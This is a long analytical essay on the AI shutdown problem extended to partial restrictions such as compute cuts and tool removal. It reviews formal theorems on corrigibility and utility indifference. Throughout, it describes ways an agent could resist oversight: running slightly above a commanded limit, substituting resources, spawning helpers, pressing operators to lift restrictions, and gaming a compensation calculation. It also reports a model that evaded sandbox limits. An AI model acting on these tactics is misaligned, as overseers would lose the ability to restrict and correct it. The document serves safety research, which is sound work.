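# From off-switches to partial restrictions: how far the theory of the AI shutdown problem carries over

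## The shutdown problem and what changes when restrictions come in degrees

The shutdown problem is how to build an artificial agent that pursues its goals well and still lets people switch it off. An agent is a system that takes many steps on its own to pursue an objective, such as a program that writes and tests software overnight. The problem arises when a system has both the information that people could switch it off and a means of stopping them. Most software raises no difficulty because it can't affect its own off-switch. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) gives the example of MuZero, a game-playing system from DeepMind that has neither the information nor the means.

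*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) named the shutdown problem. Its wider subject was corrigibility, a system's readiness to tolerate or help with its makers' attempts to correct it. The paper used the off-switch as a small model of that question, not as a plan to fit buttons to real machines. Thornley later described the task as designing agents that shut down when someone presses the button, don't try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursue goals competently. The last requirement is there because developers might well pass over an agent that is safe to switch off but otherwise useless.

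### Why an agent would avoid shutdown

The basic argument is that an agent can have a reason to resist shutdown even without a survival instinct. An agent whose job is to fetch coffee will fail if it is shut down first. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". The same applies to making paperclips or curing a disease. Soares and colleagues generalise the argument using a utility function, a rule that gives every outcome a score. For almost any such function, they argue, an agent that maximises the score can reach a higher one by continuing to operate. This gives it a reason to disable the shutdown code, block the button, talk its programmers out of pressing it, or build other agents that have no button. Saying that an agent "wants" something is shorthand here for how it behaves.

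Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, tried to make the claim about "almost any" goal exact. They work with Markov decision processes, in which an agent moves among a finite number of states and collects a reward that depends on the state it is in. They hold the environment fixed, vary the rewards, and ask what the best policy does. In their main illustration, the agent can enter a room on the right, a room on the left, or a shutdown state that it never leaves. Each room has two states. The agent can stay in either state of the right-hand room, but in the left-hand room it can stay in only one and must leave the other each time it enters.

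"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" defines the power of a state as the best value the agent can obtain from there, averaged over possible reward functions and corrected for discounting and for the reward the agent gets just for being there. With rewards drawn evenly between 0 and 1, shutdown has power 1/2 and the right-hand room 2/3. The left-hand room has power (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ), where γ is the weight on the next step relative to the present one; for γ = 0.5 that is about 0.61. The general result is that if the futures open from one state include a copy of those open from another, with the states relabelled, then the first state has at least as much power under most ways of shuffling the rewards among states. It follows that policies which maximise average reward tend to avoid shutdown. The theorem also applies to confinement short of shutdown, as in the left-hand room, provided the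 futures match up in this way.

Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, reaches a similar conclusion without counting goals. If people may override an agent at any time, and an override would leave it achieving less of its goal, then the possibility of an override lowers what the agent can expect to achieve. This argument requires that the agent treat its goal as settled and see nothing to learn from being corrected, and that the goal not itself depend on the welfare of the people who can override it. Where the agent has no worthwhile way of making an override less likely, Clark says it has a regret rather than an incentive.

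Several philosophers doubt that much follows about how agents will behave. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, distinguishes the claim that something would help with many goals from the claim that agents will pursue it. Money would help with most of his own goals, but he does not rob banks, because he also cares about other things. Thorstad also gives a counterexample within the model of Turner and colleagues. In it, an agent gets a reward of 3 for shutdown, 2 for each of the two states in which it might spend its time in the left-hand room, 1 for each such state in the right-hand room, and 0 for everything else. This agent shuts itself down, because it maximises the rewards it actually has, even though most ways of reshuffling those rewards among the states would produce an agent that doesn't.

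Another of Clark's examples replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can enter but never leave. By the same counting, most agents would enter it. Anyone who replies that a sensible agent would see these states as much alike is no longer relying on the counting. Clark also cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who found that an agent with randomly selected desires is no more likely than not to choose in favour of its own survival. Clark responds that early shutdown logically hinders any goal that takes time to reach, whatever the distribution of goals. He grants that this argument establishes an incentive of unknown size and yields no prediction.

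If continuing to operate would serve an agent's goal, the agent has some reason to avoid shutdown. The strength of that reason depends on what the agent would lose by being shut down and on what else it values. Whether present-day models act on any such reason is a question for experiments.

### Measures short of shutdown

Operators can do more than switch a model off. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model built to work on its own for very long periods. Some staff had monitored access to it, but OpenAI paused all access after the model took unwanted actions, including getting around the limits of its sandbox. The company then wrote new tests based on the incidents, trained the model further and added a monitor that reads a whole run of actions instead of judging each one separately. With the monitor in place, OpenAI restored limited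 internal access. The monitor can pause a single session and alert the user, who may look at what happened and let the work continue.

OpenAI used a complete stop, a partial return and a brake on individual sessions within one episode. This account comes from OpenAI itself, and the misconduct it reports was resistance to sandbox limits and scanners, not to the pause.

Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, proposes a fuller set of controls for businesses that give agents access to their records and tools. A layer of software checks the agent's plans and actions as it works, and can respond in six ways: pause, escalate to a higher authority, narrow, modify, defer and roll back. The closest to a partial restriction is "narrow", which lets the agent proceed with a strict subset of the capabilities it had a moment earlier. If the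 agent picks a tool whose default permissions are wider than the current step requires, the software can trim those permissions for that call. Tallam treats the usual choice between allowing and denying an action as a special case, which arises when a system can intervene only at the last moment and can only let the action through or hold it indefinitely. The design has working code for the part that makes decisions but no full trial on live agents, so it is better evidence of what engineers think operators need than of what operators do.

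### Terms

A *restriction level* is how much of its authorised capacity an agent keeps, on a scale from full capacity down to shutdown, so a low level means a tight restriction. The *commanded level* is the one the operator has ordered, and the *effective capacity* is what the agent actually has. The two can differ because of the agent's own efforts or for innocent reasons, such as a revoked password that still works for an hour. A *restriction schedule* is the sequence of levels in force over an agent's run. For example, OpenAI's model went from limited access to none and then back to limited access.

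The *loss* from a restriction is how much it lowers the highest expected value the agent can achieve on its own objective, given that the agent can revise its plans in light of the restriction. It does not include losses to the operator or the customer. If a restriction only removes options, the loss cannot be negative, because any plan open to the restricted agent was open to it before. The loss is zero if the agent's favourite plan is still available. These results take two lines to derive and need no assumption about which goals are common. They also handle Thorstad's counterexample correctly, since an agent that would have shut itself down anyway loses nothing when an operator does it.

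Some restrictions reduce an amount, such as compute (processing power), running time or money, so any two levels can be ranked by how tight they are. Others reduce a set, such as the tools an agent may call or the files it may open. One of these restrictions is clearly tighter than another only if what it allows is a subset of what the other allows, which is how Tallam's design orders capabilities. Suppose an agent has a web browser and a program for running code. Losing both is a tighter restriction than losing either one, but the two single losses can't be ranked this way. Which one matters more depends on the work, since a market researcher would miss the browser more than a programmer would.

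Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the idea that power is useful for most goals. But he also proves a more general result, that one cannot always rank an agent's options by the power they give it without knowing something about its goals. An operator looking for the milder of two partial restrictions may therefore have to consider the agent's goals. Tarsney expects the idea that power is useful for most goals to predict behaviour better for agents within reach of near-absolute power, and an agent choosing between two reduced sets of tools is far from that position.

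Many real orders change restrictions on several dimensions at once. An operator might halve the compute, remove browser access and extend the deadline. The restriction level is then a list with one entry per dimension, and it is clearly tighter than before only if no entry has loosened. In Tallam's scheme, even a single permission specifies a resource, an operation, conditions of use and an expiry time.

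### A running example

Suppose an agent that keeps a share c of its full compute produces value V(c) = 100√c over one working period, measured by its own objective. The square root is an assumption, chosen because it is simple and gives diminishing returns.

| Compute share c | Value V(c) | Loss against full capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0 |
| 0.64 | 80 | 20 |
| 0.16 | 40 | 60 |
| 0 (shutdown) | 0 | 100 |

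The agent loses 20 points of value when the first 36 points of compute are removed, and 40 when the last 16 are removed. If value were proportional to compute, with V(c) = 100c, each loss would equal the cut. If the task needed a minimum amount of compute, the agent would lose nothing until compute fell below that minimum, and then it would lose everything. Setting the value of shutdown at zero is a convention that doesn't affect the losses.

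If the periods don't affect one another, the value of a schedule is the sum of the values of its periods. Four periods with c at 1, 0.64, 0.16 and 1 have a total value of 320, instead of 400 without the cuts. For an agent that cares only about expected value, a one-in-ten chance of shutdown is as bad as a guaranteed cut to c = 0.81. Each lowers expected value by 10, since V(0.81) = 90.

### What a switch leaves out

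Thornley's model is simple because the off-switch has only two positions. The agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent someone from pressing it, or try to get someone to press it. These actions change only the probability that the button is pressed. If it is pressed, the agent's run ends. Otherwise, the agent carries on as before. A partial restriction differs from this model in three ways.

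The agent keeps acting after a partial restriction. At c = 0.16 it still produces 40, and it keeps every permission that the order did not affect. Its behaviour under the restriction therefore matters as well as what it did to avoid it, and it may work towards *restoration*, the lifting of a restriction already in force. Soares and colleagues do give their agent one further action after the button is pressed, but only so that it can use that action to shut down. They also recognised that shutting down can take time. An agent that has started putting up a building might have to take it down again, which could keep some of the agent's parts running for hours or days.

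The agent can also resist by small amounts. A weak effort against an off-switch may shift the odds a little, but the agent still ends up either on or off, whereas a weak effort against a partial restriction can change how restricted the agent ends up. An agent ordered to run at 0.16 that keeps running at 0.17 gains about 1.2 points of value, and its operator may blame the excess on a slow rollout or a faulty meter. Such *partial resistance* weakens, delays or offsets a restriction without defeating it. But the smaller stakes also help the operator. Resisting a cut to 0.64 can gain the agent at most 20 points, against 100 for resisting shutdown, so a risk or penalty too small to deter it from resisting shutdown may be enough to deter it from resisting the cut.

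Finally, the agent can use *substitution*, making up for a restricted capacity by using more of another. Suppose that only total processor-hours matter to its task. If the agent can run about 56 per cent longer, it avoids the loss of 20 from a cut to 0.64, because 0.64 × 1.5625 = 1. Its effective compute share is still exactly the commanded one, and it has disobeyed no order. Paying for an outside service or handing work to a second agent with its own allowance might also work. After a shutdown, the agent has only the substitutes it arranged beforehand.

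## Axioms and impossibility theorems restated for restriction levels

Formal work on the shutdown problem begins with lists of requirements, and each list presupposes a switch. Soares and colleagues drew up theirs for a model with three steps. The agent acts, the programmers press the button or leave it alone, and the agent acts once more. The programmers have one utility function for normal operation, which may contain mistakes, and another that rewards shutting down. They want to combine the two into a single function that meets five desiderata:

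1. The agent has an incentive to shut down if someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent the pressing.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or to get someone else to press it.
4. It has an incentive to build sub-agents and successors only insofar as they also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise it maximises the utility function for normal operation.

Soares and colleagues knew of no function that met all five requirements. A decade later, Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, repeated them and judged that existing proposals still met them only partly. His own proposal gives obedience strict priority over the task, and it too has a single off action.

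The obvious way to combine the two functions is to use the normal one if the button stays unpressed and a fixed payoff for shutting down if someone presses it. Two theorems by Soares and colleagues show that this can give the agent an incentive to prevent or cause a press. Suppose normal operation is worth 100, the chance of a press is 0.5, and the agent can lower that chance to 0.3, but doing so reduces the value of normal operation by 5. If s is the payoff for shutting down on command, leaving the button alone is worth 50 + 0.5s and interfering is worth 66.5 + 0.3s, so the agent interferes whenever s is below 82.5. If it can instead raise the chance to 0.7 with the same reduction, it does so whenever s is above 107.5. Between those values it leaves the button alone, but only because interfering makes normal operation less valuable. Without that reduction, s would have to be exactly 100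 for the agent to have no incentive to interfere.

Thornley's three-part version covers the same requirements except the fourth desideratum, which concerns created agents. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) also drops the ban on causing shutdown requests, because an agent heading for a disaster might do well to prompt such a request.

### Shutdown instructability

*Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) defines shutdown instructability as a joint property of an agent and its overseer. It has three parts. The agent is obedient if a shutdown request makes it and any sub-agents shut down with probability 1. It ensures vigilance if the overseer requests shutdown whenever, on the information available, letting the agent continue has a lower expected value for the overseer than stopping it. It is cautious if stopping it has an expected value of at least zero for the overseer. Without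 caution, an agent could avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable. Carey and Everitt prove that any agent with all three properties has an expected value of at least zero for the overseer.

The paper explicitly treats a single, binary instruction. A footnote handles longer interactions by defining a separate one-step problem at each moment. The paper considers the binary case the key to the general one partly because a system that has shut down is unlikely to resist further corrections. That reason does not apply to an agent running at 16% of its compute, which can still resist the next order.

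The theorem extends to levels with a short proof, though Carey and Everitt do not state the extension. Suppose the agent always runs at exactly the commanded level, the overseer never commands a level that looks worse than shutdown, and shutdown has an expected value of at least zero. Then the commanded level is at least as good in expectation as shutdown, so its expected value is also at least zero. This guarantee is weak, because it still holds if the overseer leaves the agent at 0.64 when 0.16 would have been far better.

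Caution also needs more thought, because a slowdown can do harm where a clean stop would not. If an agent moving a company's records to a new database stops before the switchover, the company keeps using the old one. If it slows to a sixth of its speed halfway through, staff may spend days with two databases that disagree. An operator who wants to be free to choose any level needs every level to be safe, including those between full capacity and zero.

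### The requirements for levels

None of these papers states its requirements for a range of restriction levels. The table adapts the five desiderata to such a range and adds three requirements that an off-switch does not need.

| Requirement | With a switch | With restriction levels |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance | Shut down on command | Respond to an order for any level |
| No prevention | No incentive to stop the press | No incentive to keep the level up |
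| No causing | No incentive to bring about the press | No incentive to push the level down |
| Created agents | Build only agents that obey shutdown | Build only agents that obey commanded levels, within the creator's own allowance |
| Task | Otherwise pursue the task | Pursue the task at every level above shutdown |
| Full compliance | Already part of shutting down | Bring effective capacity all the way to the commanded level |
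| No offsetting | Matters only for arrangements made beforehand | Do not use substitution to defeat the restriction |
| No pressure for restoration | Does not arise after shutdown | Do not push operators to lift the restriction |

The requirement on created agents needs its extra clause because agents can each obey the commanded level and still exceed it together. An agent at 0.16 could start three helpers that also run at 0.16, and the four would use 0.64 in total. This problem does not arise with an off-switch, because agents that have all shut down use nothing.

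The requirement to pursue the task changes under partial restriction because the agent has to obey and do its job at the same time. In the 2015 model, it either shuts down or does its job. An agent that does its job as well as it can at 0.64 will look for ways around the shortage, and some of these are substitution, such as running for longer. Whether the operator minds depends on the reason for the order. A longer run may be acceptable if the order was meant to free processors for other users, but it defeats the purpose if the order was meant to limit how much the agent gets done before someone checks its work.

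Full compliance is a separate requirement from responding to the order, because an agent told to go to 0.16 can respond by going to 0.17.

As for restoration, Carey and Everitt point out that their definition allows manipulation about matters other than shutdown. In their example, an agent cures cancer while manipulating the human into giving it more compute. Because the agent does more good than harm, a vigilant overseer need not shut it down, and it still counts as shutdown instructable. An operator who has just cut the agent's compute needs to prevent this kind of manipulation. But the requirement can't forbid all communication. An agent that truthfully reports that it won't finish by Friday at 0.16 gives its operator useful information, even if the report makes restoration more likely.

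### Thornley's First Theorem, condition by condition

The 2015 theorems apply to agents that maximise expected utility. Thornley's First Theorem covers a wider class, because it starts from conditions on an agent's preferences. It concerns the simple off-switch, where the agent's actions alter only the chance of a press. An agent that meets the theorem's six conditions will reliably try to prevent the press if it prefers the prospect of carrying on to the prospect of shutdown, and to cause the press if it has the opposite preference.

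Three of the conditions need no change for restriction levels. Under Transitivity, an agent that weakly prefers X to Y and Y to Z also weakly prefers X to Z. Under Option Set Independence, the agent's preference between two prospects doesn't depend on which other options are available, so adding the option of a cut to 0.64 can't reverse a preference between full capacity and shutdown. Under Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries, the agent is indifferent to moving probability between prospects it ranks as equal.

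Backward Induction requires the agent to predict what it would get or choose at the next step and to value its present actions accordingly. The agent has little to predict about the branch where it is shut down, but for a cut to a lower level, it has to work out its best plan at that level, including any substitutes it could find for what it lost.

Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation means that the agent cares about the results of interfering and not about the interference itself. This seems the natural condition to break, since developers could train an agent to dislike interfering. Thornley doubts that this would work, because the agent might learn to avoid only the methods it encountered in training, such as blocking access to the button, and not others, such as building a decoy. Its dislike might also be too weak when it has enough to gain. With restriction levels, training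 has more methods to cover, because running slightly over the limit or under-reporting usage now counts as interference. But the agent has less to gain from interfering, so a weaker dislike may be enough.

Under the remaining condition, Better Chances, an agent prefers X to Y exactly when it prefers a higher chance of X, with Y as the alternative, to a lower one. The proof relies mainly on this condition, because an agent that prefers carrying on will prefer whichever action makes carrying on more likely. If there are only two levels, say 0.64 and 0.16, the theorem holds unchanged, because the proof requires only that the agent can predict what follows in each case, not that the run ends after a press.

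With three or more possible levels, the proof needs a stronger condition than Better Chances, because an agent might shift probability from level 0.16 to level 0.64 while the chances of full capacity and shutdown stay the same. Better Chances compares mixtures of two prospects, and by itself it doesn't guarantee that an agent will ignore the parts that two gambles share. The standard independence axiom of expected utility theory does guarantee this. Any agent that maximises expected value satisfies that axiom, including the agent in the running example. However, the graded theorem covers a somewhat narrower class of agents than Thornley's original.

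The theorem's limitation to actions that alter only the chances of a cut also becomes more serious. An agent that rents outside processors in advance makes itself better off under a cut without making the cut any less likely, and the theorem's setting excludes that kind of action. Partial resistance is easier to fit in, because one can treat an effective capacity of 0.17 as one more level. The number of levels then depends on how finely the agent can adjust its own capacity, and those adjustments may be much finer than the ones the operator can order.

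### How many equalities the agent must satisfy

An agent that meets the conditions and can rank the prospects it is comparing will leave the level alone only if it is exactly indifferent between every pair of levels it could influence. Four levels make six pairs, but indifference is transitive for such an agent, so three equalities are enough: full capacity with 0.64, 0.64 with 0.16, and 0.16 with shutdown. A switch requires one equality, n levels require n − 1, and a continuous dial requires an equality at every point.

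In the running example, a designer could try to secure the equalities by adding 0, 20, 60 and 100 points at the four levels, which brings each total to 100. This is utility indifference in its simplest form. Suppose the designer underestimates the value of working at 0.64 as 78 and adds 22, so that level is now worth 102. The agent will try to move down to it from full capacity, and once there it will resist both a further cut and a return to full capacity. This one error breaks the equality for three of the six pairs of levels. It also makes the agent steer towards an intermediate level, which isn't possible with a two-position switch.

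Thornley illustrates how easily indifference breaks with two identical envelopes, each holding three dollar bills. A person has no reason to choose one over the other until someone adds a dollar to either, which makes that envelope the clear choice. An agent that gives up nothing by manipulating will likewise act on even the smallest difference.

Manipulating usually loses an agent some points, so compensation need not be exact to remove the incentive. Suppose an agent can shift 0.2 of probability from one level to another but loses 5 points whichever level results. It gains from doing so only if the levels differ in value by more than 25 points. It would therefore tolerate a cut to 0.64 without compensation, since the difference is 20, but it would resist shutdown. A restricted agent bears the loss at either level because it keeps working at both. In the 2015 model, an agent that interferes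 and still gets shut down receives the fixed payoff with no deduction.

### Useful agents and patient agents

Thornley's Second Theorem explains why it isn't enough to make an agent indifferent between shutdown and continued operation in one case. It adds Completeness, the condition that for any two prospects the agent either prefers one or is indifferent. If such an agent is indifferent between X and Y, then it must also prefer to Y anything it prefers to X. In Thornley's example, an agent can discover from 0 to 5 facts in a short run or a long one, and it prefers more facts to fewer when the runs have the same length. The agent can lack a preference in at most 6 of the 36 possible pairings of a short run with a long one. The post *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* makes the same argument with three outcomes, A1, A2 and shutdown. An agent that will spend resources to get from A1 to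 A2 can't be indifferent both between A1 and shutdown and between A2 and shutdown.

The proof doesn't depend on the length of the runs, so it also applies to runs at different levels. With four levels and six possible results at each, there are 216 pairs that cross levels, and the agent can lack a preference in at most 36 of them, or one in six, the same proportion as before. Adding levels increases the number of comparisons that can give the agent a reason to interfere, but it doesn't make any single comparison more likely to do so.

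So in practice, fixed compensation won't work for long. If the agent gets an easy batch of work and the values in the running example double, the bonus of 20 for running at 0.64 has to double too. One response is to let the compensation vary with the agent's prospects, which Thornley notes violates Option Set Independence. Thornley himself was exploring another response, which is to give up Completeness and train agents whose preferences have gaps.

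Thornley's Third Theorem drops the assumption that an agent can interfere with shutdown without giving anything up, so the sacrifice might deter it. The theorem assumes instead that the agent is patient, meaning it will sometimes accept less now for more later. In one of his examples, an agent would rather discover 101 facts at the second step than 50 at the first. If it would otherwise be shut down after discovering the 50, it will give them all up to prevent the shutdown and discover 101 instead. More patient agents will give up more, but an agent with no patience at all is of little use.

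The proof compares an ordinary run with one that shutdown cuts short, and it still works if a restricted run replaces the shortened one. However, the amount the agent will give up to avoid the intervention changes. If a restriction would leave the agent with 81 facts at the second step instead of 101, an agent that values facts equally at both steps will give up at most 20 at the first step to avoid it. If the restriction lasted ten steps and removed 20 facts at each, the limit would be 200. A mild restriction is therefore hard to impose on a patient agent mainly when the agent expects it to last.

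Nayebi proves a different kind of impossibility result. No single reward function can make an agent satisfy all five desiderata across all environments with these three features: an off action that yields zero reward forever, an action that tampers with the reward and fixes it at more than twice the normal maximum, and a set of catastrophic states that the reward wrongly scores as positive. The result doesn't cover restriction levels, but tampering is clearly a greater worry with an agent that is still running. An agent at 0.16 that can still reach the tampering action, and that gives later rewards enough weight, has the same reason to take it as an agent at full capacity. A restriction that removes access to the action would help more than one that halves the compute.

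### Whether the order itself changes what the agent prefers

Thorstad accepts the First Theorem's proof but questions its relevance, because the theorem describes an agent that nobody has yet asked to shut down. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting than leave it alone but drops it when told to. He adds a step to the model in which a human may ask the agent to shut down before it decides whether to interfere, and he argues that the request changes two things.

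A request to shut down gives the agent evidence that carrying on would have terrible results, especially if the human can convey how worried they are. The agent should think such results more likely, and may then prefer to shut down even if it has no special dislike of interfering with the button. A request also means that interfering would go against what the human has asked for. An agent that respects human preferences may object to touching the button after someone has told it to stop, even if it has nothing against touching the button otherwise. Such an agent no longer meets the condition of Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation.

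Thorstad is concerned with existential catastrophe and doesn't discuss mild restrictions, but we can test his argument about evidence on them with invented figures. Suppose an agent thinks its present plan has a 1 per cent chance of leading to disaster. Operators order shutdown in half the cases where the plan would lead to disaster and in 1 per cent of the cases where it wouldn't. After a shutdown order, the agent should put the chance of disaster at about 34 per cent. If it loses 100 points by shutting down, it will prefer to comply when it counts disaster as a loss of more than about 300 points.

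A cut to 0.64 is more routine than a shutdown. Suppose operators order one 30 per cent of the time when they foresee a disaster and 15 per cent of the time when they don't, because other jobs need the processors. Given such an order, the chance of disaster is only about 2 per cent. The agent gives up just 20 points by complying, but even if the cut would be certain to avert the disaster, it will prefer to comply only if it counts the disaster as a loss of more than about 1,000 points. Compared with shutdown, the agent gives up less, but the order is weaker evidence of disaster by a larger factor. If operators made routine cuts only 3 per cent of the time, the threshold would be about 220, and the agent would have a stronger reason to accept the cut than to accept shutdown. A mild restriction therefore weakens Thorstad's point if operators use such restrictions freely, but can strengthen it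 if routine use is rare.

A mild order can even reassure the agent that receives it. If operators who foresee a disaster nearly always choose shutdown, an agent that receives a cut to 0.64 can infer that they probably don't foresee one. For example, if the agent initially puts the chance of disaster at 1 per cent, and operators order the cut in 1 per cent of dangerous cases and 15 per cent of the others, the order lowers the agent's estimate to less than 0.1 per cent. The agent then has less reason than before to fear the consequences of exceeding its limit.

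The argument from respect for human preferences carries over better to partial restrictions. An agent that objects to disobedience as such will object to disobeying an order to cut compute, just as it would an order to shut down. If its objection instead depends on how much the human minds, the objection will be weak where partial resistance is most tempting, since few operators care much whether an agent runs at 0.16 or 0.17.

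Both arguments require an agent that cares about what the human knows or wants, and Thorstad puts the burden on his opponents to show that future agents won't. Soares and colleagues had already given a reason for caution in 2015. Suppose programmers build an agent to maximise people's inner satisfaction, expecting to correct it by expressing dissatisfaction. It might investigate which drugs satisfy people most and still resist any attempt to stop it handing them out. The agent learns from people, but only about what satisfies them, and its makers' mistake was to give it that goal. Thorstad could answer that such an agent is badly confused about what people want, and that his opponents still have to show that such agents are likely. Neither side has shown how often a capable agent would treat an order as evidence about the right thing to do.

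Thorstad also criticises a theorem by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar (2023) on trained agents. They assume that training settles how an agent behaves in situations it has met and leaves every compatible reward function equally likely elsewhere. In a new situation, the agent can shut down or move on to other unfamiliar states, including at least one it can keep returning to. Swapping the rewards of the shutdown state and the recurring state turns any reward function that favours shutdown into an equally likely one under which a patient enough agent does not shut down. With many recurring states, shutdown becomes very unlikely. Thorstad rejects the equal-likelihood assumption because trained systems do generalise. For example, a system that has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one.

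The theorem is also weaker for partial restrictions that only delay an agent. The swap works because an agent that shuts down can never reach the recurring state. An agent that has lost some compute may still reach that state a little later, and the delay hardly matters if the agent is patient. The argument applies again when a restriction makes a state unreachable, as when an agent loses its browser and the work exists only on the web.

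## Utility indifference over a continuum of levels

Utility indifference removes an agent's incentive to influence an order by adding to its utility whatever the order would take away. Stuart Armstrong proposed it in a 2010 technical report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Arbital's online article *Utility indifference* explains the reasoning. Adding a constant to a utility function doesn't change which action scores best, so a designer can add one to the function that applies after an order without changing what the agent then does. The constant changes only how the agent compares getting the order with not getting it.

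The right constant is hard to choose in advance. In *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, Holtman (2020) simulated an agent that runs a car factory and earns 2 points for each petrol car and 1 for each electric car. After six steps, people press a button that makes petrol cars worth −2, and the agent switches to electric ones. The agent can also give up one car in ten to lobby for an earlier or later press, and with these rewards it lobbies for a later one. When Holtman raised the reward for electric cars built after the press to 1.5, the agent lobbied less. At 2 it stopped, and at 2.5 it lobbied for an earlier press. Because the agent keeps working after the press, the factory is closer to a partial restriction than to an off-switch, although the button changes the agent's goal rather than its capacity.

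Armstrong's answer was to let the agent calculate the balancing amount itself when the order arrives.

### The compensating term

In the three-step model of Soares and colleagues, call the agent's first action a. If nobody presses the button, the agent maximises the normal utility function U_N. After a press, it maximises the shutdown function U_S plus a term f(a):

f(a) = E[U_N | no press; a] − E[U_S | press; a]

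E stands for the expected value given that the agent took action a. The U_N term gives the agent the utility it would have expected if nobody had pressed the button. The U_S term subtracts the utility it expects to gain from shutting down well. The agent therefore expects E[U_N | no press; a] whether or not the button is pressed. Because f depends on a, the compensation changes with the agent's prospects, which a fixed amount cannot do. Carey and Everitt trace the compensation to this paper and to a 2017 paper by Armstrong and Xavier O'Rourke.

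Holtman adapted the term to an agent that acts over many steps. His agent receives a one-time reward when the button is pressed, equal to the highest value it could expect from then on under the old rewards minus the highest it can expect under the new ones. With this added reward, the simulated agent built petrol cars until the button was pressed at the usual time and electric cars afterwards, however much lobbying power Holtman gave it.

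Two earlier versions failed in the same simulator. The formula above depends on what the agent would expect if there were no press. If the agent can predict the press with certainty, that condition has zero probability and the expectation is undefined. When Holtman set the undefined value to zero, the lobbying returned. He also tried dropping the conditions about the press while still starting the calculation one step before it. A powerful enough lobbyist then pushed for an earlier press, because the calculation counted its last nine petrol cars at 2 points each under the old rewards and −2 each under the new, which gave it an unearned bonus of 36 points. The same mistake with a cut to 0.64 would give the agent 20 points for a period that it had already worked at full capacity.

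### A compensation for each level

None of these papers sets out the term for a range of restriction levels, but the extension is short. A partial restriction leaves the agent's goal alone and reduces what it can do. Write V(c; a) for the best value the agent can expect at level c after its earlier action a. The compensation at that level is

K(c; a) = V(1; a) − V(c; a)

This is the loss from the restriction, so the four levels of the running example again receive 0, 20, 60 and 100 points.

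At every level the agent's value and compensation now add up to V(1; a). If p(c; a) is the chance of ending up at level c after action a, the agent's expected total is

Σ p(c; a) [V(c; a) + K(c; a)] = V(1; a)

because the probabilities sum to 1. The chances of the various levels have dropped out, so the agent will not give up even a small amount of value to change them. For a continuous dial, the sum becomes an integral and the result is the same. It matches a theorem that Soares and colleagues proved for the button, although their version of the term also rewards an agent for arranging a press after bad news.

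### When designers misjudge the loss

If the designers set the compensation in advance and assumed that value is proportional to compute, they would choose 100(1 − c). The true loss is 100(1 − √c), so the compensation would be too large by 100(√c − c).

| Compute share c | Value V(c) | True loss | Compensation paid | Agent's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 0.64 | 80 | 20 | 36 | 116 |
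| 0.25 | 50 | 50 | 75 | 125 |
| 0.16 | 40 | 60 | 84 | 124 |
| 0 (shutdown) | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The compensation is exact at full capacity and at shutdown, so an off-switch would work perfectly with this agent, and testing only the switch would reveal no incentive to interfere. With a dial, the agent's total peaks at a quarter of full compute, 25 points above either end, so the agent would seek that level and resist leaving it in either direction.

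Soares and colleagues warned that an agent given too much utility for being shut down might do deliberate harm to get its programmers to press the button. An agent given too much utility for intermediate restrictions would instead aim to cause enough concern to be restricted but not enough to be shut down.

How the linear payment errs depends on the task. If value grows with the square of compute, V(c) = 100c², the payment is too small in the middle. The agent's total falls to 75 at c = 0.5, and an agent restricted to that level would gain 25 points by getting itself shut down instead. If the task needs half the full compute and gains nothing from more, the total is 150 at c = 0.5 and only about 50 just below it. That agent would seek a cut to one half and strongly resist any further reduction.

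Whether the agent acts on such an error depends on how many points it loses by interfering. In the earlier example, the agent gives up 5 points to shift 0.2 of probability, so a gap of 25 only just makes up the loss. If giving up 5 points shifts 0.25 of probability, any gap above 20 is enough.

Measuring the loss at a few intermediate levels reduces the excess compensation. If the designers know the true values at 0.64 and 0.16 and draw straight lines between the known points, the largest excess falls from 25 to 10 and occurs at c = 0.04, close to shutdown, where value changes fastest with compute. Adding a measurement at 0.04 reduces the largest excess to 5, at c = 0.01. For tasks like this one, designers should take most of their measurements near the bottom of the range.

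Armstrong's approach avoids the table by having the agent calculate its own loss. The compensation is then correct by the agent's own estimate, which is the only estimate that affects its choices. But the agent can gain by changing the result of the calculation. Holtman found a case of this, which he calls virtual self-sabotage. His agent built a device that would slow electric car production only if it detected the reward function used to calculate the payment. The device never slowed the real factory, but it lowered the amount that the calculation subtracted, so the agent received a larger payment and began lobbying for an earlier press. With restriction levels, an agent that produces 40 at 0.16 but gets the calculation to return 25 would receive 75 points instead of 60. Holtman removed the incentive by redesigning the calculation so that no such device could distinguish the two cases.

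### Compensation has to follow every change

Suppose operators cut the agent to 0.16 and it receives its 60 points once. The 60 points are then a constant and don't affect its later choices. Its total is 100 at 0.16, but it would be 140 at 0.64 and 160 at full capacity. The agent has as much to gain from restoration as one that never received compensation.

In Holtman's simulations the button stays pressed, so the agent needs to be compensated only once. An operator who may later lift a restriction has to recalculate the compensation when doing so. If the level rises from 0.16 to 0.64, the compensation must fall from 60 to 20, a deduction of 40 points.

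The duration of a restriction matters too. Suppose operators cut the agent's capacity to 0.16 with two periods left and pay it 120 points for both. If they restore full capacity after one period, the agent gets 120 + 40 + 100 = 260 points, compared with 200 for two unrestricted periods. It therefore gains 60 points from early restoration unless they take back the second period's payment. Paying period by period avoids the problem here. With capacity levels of 1, 0.64, 0.16 and 1 over four periods, the agent earns 320 points, and payments of 0, 20, 60 and 0 bring its total to 400, the same as for four unrestricted periods.

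This is easy only because the periods in the running example don't affect one another. Soares and colleagues note that an agent with many actions and observations needs a separate bonus and penalty for every partial history (each possible sequence of events so far). Four levels over four periods allow 256 restriction schedules, before counting the agent's actions and observations.

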